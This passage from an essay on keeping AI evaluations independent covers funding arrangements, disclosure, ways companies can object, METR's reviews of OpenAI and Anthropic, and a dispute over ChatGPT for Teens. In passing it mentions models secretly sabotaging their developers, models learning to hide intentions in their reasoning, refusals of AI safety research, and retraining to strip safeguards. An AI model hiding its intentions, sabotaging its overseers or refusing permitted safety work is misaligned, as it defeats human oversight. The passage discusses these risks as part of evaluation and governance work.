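Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Evaluators who worked with only one company would have to move on after a set period.

With such a fund, evaluators would not need to please a particular company to get their next contract. But the companies could still stop contributing as a group if they disliked the results, unless the law required them to pay. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, should start the fund, which could give the companies considerable influence over its rules. Evaluators would also still need each company's permission to see its records.

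The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and much of the rest from the motor industry. It began in 1980, after car makers and the EPA discussed how to produce science that people could trust.

The EPA and the industry sponsors have to agree on the board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), but the board doesn't need their approval to appoint the institute's two scientific committees. One committee selects the research through open competition, and the other reviews the results. The institute publishes all of its results, positive or negative, with the reviewers' commentary. HEI Energy, an affiliate, has copied this structure to study oil and gas development.

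This is probably the best model for funding long-term research on chatbots. Neither sponsor can pick a sympathetic researcher or suppress a paper, and an agency that regulates an industry usually wants different things than the companies in it do. The institute still depends on both sponsors to keep paying, and they could agree on a timid board. It was also slow to start. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review, found that it had completed only 4 of its 49 projects after six years. A chatbot company might replace its model many times in that period. An AI version of the institute would also need a separate right to data, because scientists can't buy OpenAI's chat logs the way they can buy a car and measure its exhaust.

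### Disclosure and selection by outsiders

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the social media study suggests that journals need to enforce it better. Authors could replace the usual declaration of no competing interests with a specific statement that no company in the field has funded, employed or worked with them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list their own ties in detail, including events where Google and Meta paid for accommodation.

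In the invented example, full disclosure would show readers that papers with company support report harm 20% of the time and papers without it report harm 80% of the time. That is useful, but readers still wouldn't know which group is right. Disclosure in published papers also wouldn't reveal who applied for support and didn't get it, so companies should publish the topics and methods of the proposals they reject, without naming the applicants.

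A company can avoid the problem of selecting researchers itself by letting outsiders choose them, as Medtronic did when it gave its trial data to Yale. But a panel of leading experts may have many company ties, since nearly all of the most published social media researchers do. The panel may also prefer famous applicants, who are famous partly because of earlier company support.

A lottery would help with both problems. The panel would screen proposals only for competence and safety, and those that pass would enter a random draw for the data. Groups with different methods would have the same chance of access. The company would still decide what data exists, and the winners might still worry about keeping their access.

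Researchers could use the lottery to test whether working with the company biases them. A year after the draw, they could give the winners and losers the same set of anonymised chats and ask how many show harm. If the winners reported clearly less harm, working with the company would be the likely cause, because only chance decided who won.

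## How companies can disagree without controlling the findings

Researchers chosen by lottery and paid from an independent fund would still make mistakes, and the company they study may be the first to notice. It knows how its product works and may hold records that prove a finding wrong, but it also has a reason to dispute correct findings. Companies therefore need ways to object that let readers see both the finding and the objection.

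### Five ways to object

A company has five main options, listed here from the least control over the researchers' text to the most.

| Form of objection | What the company can do to the text | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Published reply | Nothing | Disputes about what a result means |
| Separate report | Nothing | Disputes that depend on the company's own records |
| Comments that the authors may reject | Suggest changes before publication | Factual errors and faulty tests |
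| Redaction on named grounds | Remove listed kinds of material, such as personal data | Studies that use confidential material |
| Approval | Block the text or insist on any change | Very little that the other four don't cover |

A published reply is the easiest form of disagreement to defend. Knoll published one in the same issue of JAMA as Betty Dong's study of Synthroid, so doctors could read both. A separate report can add evidence that outsiders lack, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack did, though readers usually can't check that evidence.

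A company's comments on a draft are more useful than a reply after publication because researchers can fix mistakes before anyone reads them. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, improved part of their method after Anthropic commented on their draft. But researchers who want access again may accept comments they disagree with. Some scientific journals publish referees' comments alongside the authors' answers, and AI evaluators could publish a company's comments and their own answers in the same way.

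Redaction makes sense only if the company has shared something confidential. When researchers test ChatGPT through ordinary accounts, OpenAI should need only a chance to comment and a right of reply.

### METR's recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI and METR left an unusually full record of a disagreement over gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and retrain it without its safeguards. Before the release, OpenAI retrained a copy to see whether a malicious user could make the model dangerously good at biology or hacking. It then asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the method.

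METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

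The two counts may differ because METR considers one urgent recommendation only partly met. OpenAI used the model card, the document it released with the model, to explain why it rejected suggestions. For example, reviewers had suggested running more of the tests with elaborate supporting software, and OpenAI answered that its partial experiments pointed to limited gains. Other experts can now judge whether that was a good reason.

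The recommendation that OpenAI partly met was probably the most important. METR had noticed that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, beat the expert benchmark on three of four biology tests, so whether a model counted as highly capable might depend on the fourth, ProtocolQA. OpenAI corrected errors in that test and added similar material to the retraining. METR also asked for clear criteria for calling a model highly capable. OpenAI replied that it used a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed the thresholds after it saw the results.

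OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post, and METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request. METR's discussion of this same recommendation had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. METR removed the mention because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change, and it deserves credit for disclosing the edit. But the edit affected the main point still in dispute, and readers can't judge whether the missing comparison would have embarrassed OpenAI.

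The adoption rate of about half means little by itself. OpenAI had asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and a company can raise its adoption rate by inviting only easy suggestions. METR also didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights at all. A list of recommendations, answers and reasons is still much more informative than a statement that outside experts reviewed the work, and it would work equally well for research on chatbots and mental health.

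### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has tried a different arrangement, in which it publishes a report arguing that a risk is low, and METR publishes a critique. METR grades each problem it finds as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem is one that is likely to affect the report's main conclusion.

The first critique was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's report on the danger that its models might secretly work against people. An early version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant problems, some of them new.

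In one exchange, Anthropic corrected an error in what it had told METR. Developers who penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions. Anthropic at first told METR that it had put only negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also got permission to check the company's answers for misleading claims by questioning employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

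Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions as well. METR considered four things:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed
- whether its stated reasons were sound
- whether it had struck a fair balance between its own interests and the public's
- whether the missing material mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR thought the 2025 redactions were justified, but it recommended that Anthropic summarise some of what it had removed about the differences between its models. Anthropic then added a description of what it had shared with METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, assessed five redactions. METR broadly accepted them all, but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. It also noted that a passage removed to protect intellectual property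 contained none, although it was commercially sensitive.

This is a good way to handle redactions, because readers get an informed opinion on each decision without seeing the redacted material. It has gaps, though. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published other things it had told METR privately. METR also marked some of its criticisms as resolved by private correspondence. For example, it had wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained, and METR dropped the point, but readers don't learn the explanation.

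A survey of 16 Anthropic employees shows why outsiders should keep asking questions. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 first answered that it probably could or already did. Anthropic contacted those five again, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. In March 2026 METR criticised this wording but accepted that all five had changed their answers. By May METR had learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

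METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrected the record. It also noted that the most reassuring answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have counted as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research.

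METR published two versions of this review, one based on the report as METR first received it and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR recommends that readers use the first. Other evaluators should also publish both versions. If a company fixes its errors during the review and the public sees only the corrected text, readers can't tell how reliable the company was before an outsider checked.

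Anthropic had a veto over the reviews in March and May but didn't use it, though METR reworded one minor point in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had given up the veto by November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which is awkward for a company to have on the public record. It would be a harder test if METR rejected a report's main conclusion, which it didn't do in any of these four reviews.

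### The cover of Science

In 2023, the journal Science put the first papers from the 2020 election studies on its cover under the words "Wired to Split". The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta and outside researchers had asked the journal to add a question mark, to reflect the uncertainty of the results. Science declined and said its presentation was fair. One of its staff had told Meta in an email that the research suggested the company's algorithms were an important part of what kept people divided.

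Meta had the better argument about the cover, because the experiments on people's feeds had detected no effect on polarisation. The fourth paper, on the news that conservatives and liberals saw, didn't test how that news affected their opinions. But Meta was less careful in its own description of the results. Talia Stroud, who co-led the academics, told the Journal that the papers didn't support all of the company's statements about them.

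Even so, it was right that Science made the decision. A journal that lets a company change its cover over a good objection will find it harder to refuse a bad one. Meta was free to object in public, and anyone could compare both sides' claims with the papers.

### Common Sense Media and ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates films, apps and other media for parents, has been OpenAI's partner, its political ally and one of its harshest critics. In January 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to write guidelines for families and pick out suitable versions of ChatGPT (Common Sense Media, 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the partnership would ensure that families and teenagers could "use our tools with confidence".

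Two years later the two organisations promoted rival ballot measures on children's safety in California, then merged them. Common Sense Media (2026) wrote the combined measure, which would have required independent audits of chatbots and alerts to parents when a child showed signs of self-harm.

In May 2026 Common Sense Media opened a testing body, the Youth AI Safety Institute. It named the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest among the funders, alongside wealthy individuals and a family foundation, but didn't say how much each would give (Common Sense Media, 2026). The Institute's board of advisers excludes current employees of its funders. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, puts the annual budget at $20 million. Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, told Hendrix that companies would have no say in the tests, the results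 or what the Institute published.

Five months later, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The Institute had tested ChatGPT before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, and it repeated the same prompts afterwards, more than 4,000 in all, so it could measure what the new protections had changed. It credited ChatGPT with refusing explicit sexual role-play, but found that the chatbot failed to refer users to crisis services in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should. Parents received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

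OpenAI said it welcomed independent evaluation but called this one inaccurate. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) describes OpenAI's objections, which are quite different in kind.

Companies and researchers may disagree about what a safeguard is for. The Institute counted it as a failure that teenagers could leave Study Hours, a setting that makes ChatGPT tutor them instead of just giving answers. OpenAI said it had designed the setting to be flexible. No experiment can settle whether teenagers should be able to leave, so a published reply is the right place for OpenAI to make its case. Parents can decide which kind of control they want, as long as OpenAI tells them that teenagers can leave this one.

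OpenAI said its larger-scale data showed that ChatGPT was displaying more hotline information to users under 18. That doesn't contradict the Institute's finding, because ChatGPT could show hotlines more often and still miss a quarter of the cases that call for one, particularly if more teenagers were in crisis.

The objection about parental alerts is the most serious. OpenAI said linking a teenager's account to a parent's takes several hours, and that the Institute had done much of its testing before linking finished. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling the delay "new information", which suggests his team didn't know about it during the tests. If so, OpenAI could have prevented much of this dispute by commenting on the test plan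 in advance. Several accounts are also much weaker evidence than more than a dozen, and the Institute should publish how long it waited on each one.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI. The funding doesn't seem to have softened the group's judgment. It had already rated ChatGPT "high risk" by May, gave it a worse rating in October, and told teenagers to stop using it, which is about as critical as anyone could expect a sponsored group to be.

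The partnership still had drawbacks. In 2024 it gave OpenAI a trusted name to reassure parents, long before Common Sense Media published these results. A harsh rating in October also doesn't show that Common Sense Media was equally frank when it negotiated the ballot measure. We will know more about its independence when the OpenAI Foundation decides whether to renew its funding. The Institute has also made its own position harder. Reed said in May that it would provide evidence and ratings but not do advocacy, and its call to stop marketing a product is easy to mistake for advocacy.

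### Agreeing on a test in advance

OpenAI and the Institute could settle the argument about alerts with an adversarial collaboration, in which two sides that disagree design a study together. Before collecting data, they agree on the method and write down what each possible result would mean. This makes it harder for either side to reject the method because it dislikes the result.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted joint studies by researchers who disagree, and took part in one himself. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it kept rising beyond that level. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral facilitator, and found in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among roughly the least happy fifth of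 people. But when supporters of two theories of consciousness ran a joint test, the results, published in 2025, went partly against both theories, and neither side abandoned its own.

The Institute believes that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive chats building up on an account, while OpenAI blames incomplete linking. Those explanations make different predictions about an account that is fully linked but new. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, two of four new accounts that had been linked for at least a day produced alerts, which is awkward for both explanations but too little to decide between them. A larger test could work like this:

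1. The two sides choose a neutral arbiter, such as a university hospital, and pay it equally.
2. Clinicians write the conversations and decide in advance which ones a parent should hear about. Half should not need an alert, such as homework about suicide prevention, because otherwise a system that alerted parents to everything would pass.
3. The arbiter opens 200 accounts, half of them new and half with four weeks of sensitive chats, and waits until every account is fully linked.
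4. It runs the conversations at random times over three months without telling OpenAI which accounts it is using.
5. Both sides publish the results in one paper, with separate comments if they still disagree.

This gives 50 new accounts that should produce an alert. The sides might agree that if at least 40 of them produce one, the Institute would withdraw its claim about account history. If fewer than 25 do, but most of the older accounts produce alerts, OpenAI would accept the claim and warn parents that alerts may not work at first. If fewer than half of the accounts in each group produce alerts, OpenAI would stop advertising the feature until it works. For any other result, they would publish the numbers without declaring a winner. A result of 40 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, so it would be unlikely if the true rate were only half.

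OpenAI might reasonably object that its reviewers would spend time on invented emergencies, but 200 conversations over three months is only about two a day. The test would show whether parents are alerted at all. It wouldn't show whether an alert helps the teenager, since some parents will respond badly.

### How each side loses credibility

A company can lose the public's trust by how it treats its critics, even if it wins the argument about a study. In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. OpenAI was defending its plan to restructure as a more conventional business against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small AI policy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand that covered his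 private messages with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees.

Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, answered that Encode had sided with Musk in court, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups, and that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode said that Musk hadn't funded it. He had given money to another of the seven, the Future of Life Institute, so OpenAI had some reason to ask. But it could have asked about Musk's money without asking for conversations with lawmakers. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, warned publicly that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

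These groups work mainly on policy and don't test chatbots. Still, a researcher who interviews former employees or bereaved families has to promise them confidentiality, and after such legal demands she may wonder whether she could keep that promise. A company that wants people to believe its objections to research should limit any legal demand to what it needs for its case, and explain the demand before its critics do.

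Researchers can lose credibility when a company uses their work as advertising. OpenAI later described the gpt-oss review as a success in which outsiders had highlighted important gaps "which were addressed". By METR's count, OpenAI had carried out eight of 17 recommendations and still hadn't published its thresholds. OpenAI did say it had rejected some suggestions, but someone who read only its summary would think METR was more satisfied than it was. Companies often ask to approve what evaluators write about them, and evaluators should ask for the same right over what companies write about their work. METR had this right over its September summary for Anthropic.

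The direct evidence on how company involvement affects trust comes mostly from medicine. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or nobody as the funder. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as when it named the NIH. The doctors marked down rigorous company trials as well as weak ones. In a 2017 experiment, John Besley and colleagues found that members of the public were also less willing to accept health research as legitimate when a company took part.

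An honest evaluator therefore probably loses some trust by disclosing a company's role, even when the work is good. But these experiments varied who paid for or took part in the research, not who controlled the text, so they don't show whether the public would trust a chatbot study more if the company could comment on it but not block it. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving people the same study with randomly assigned notes about the company's rights.
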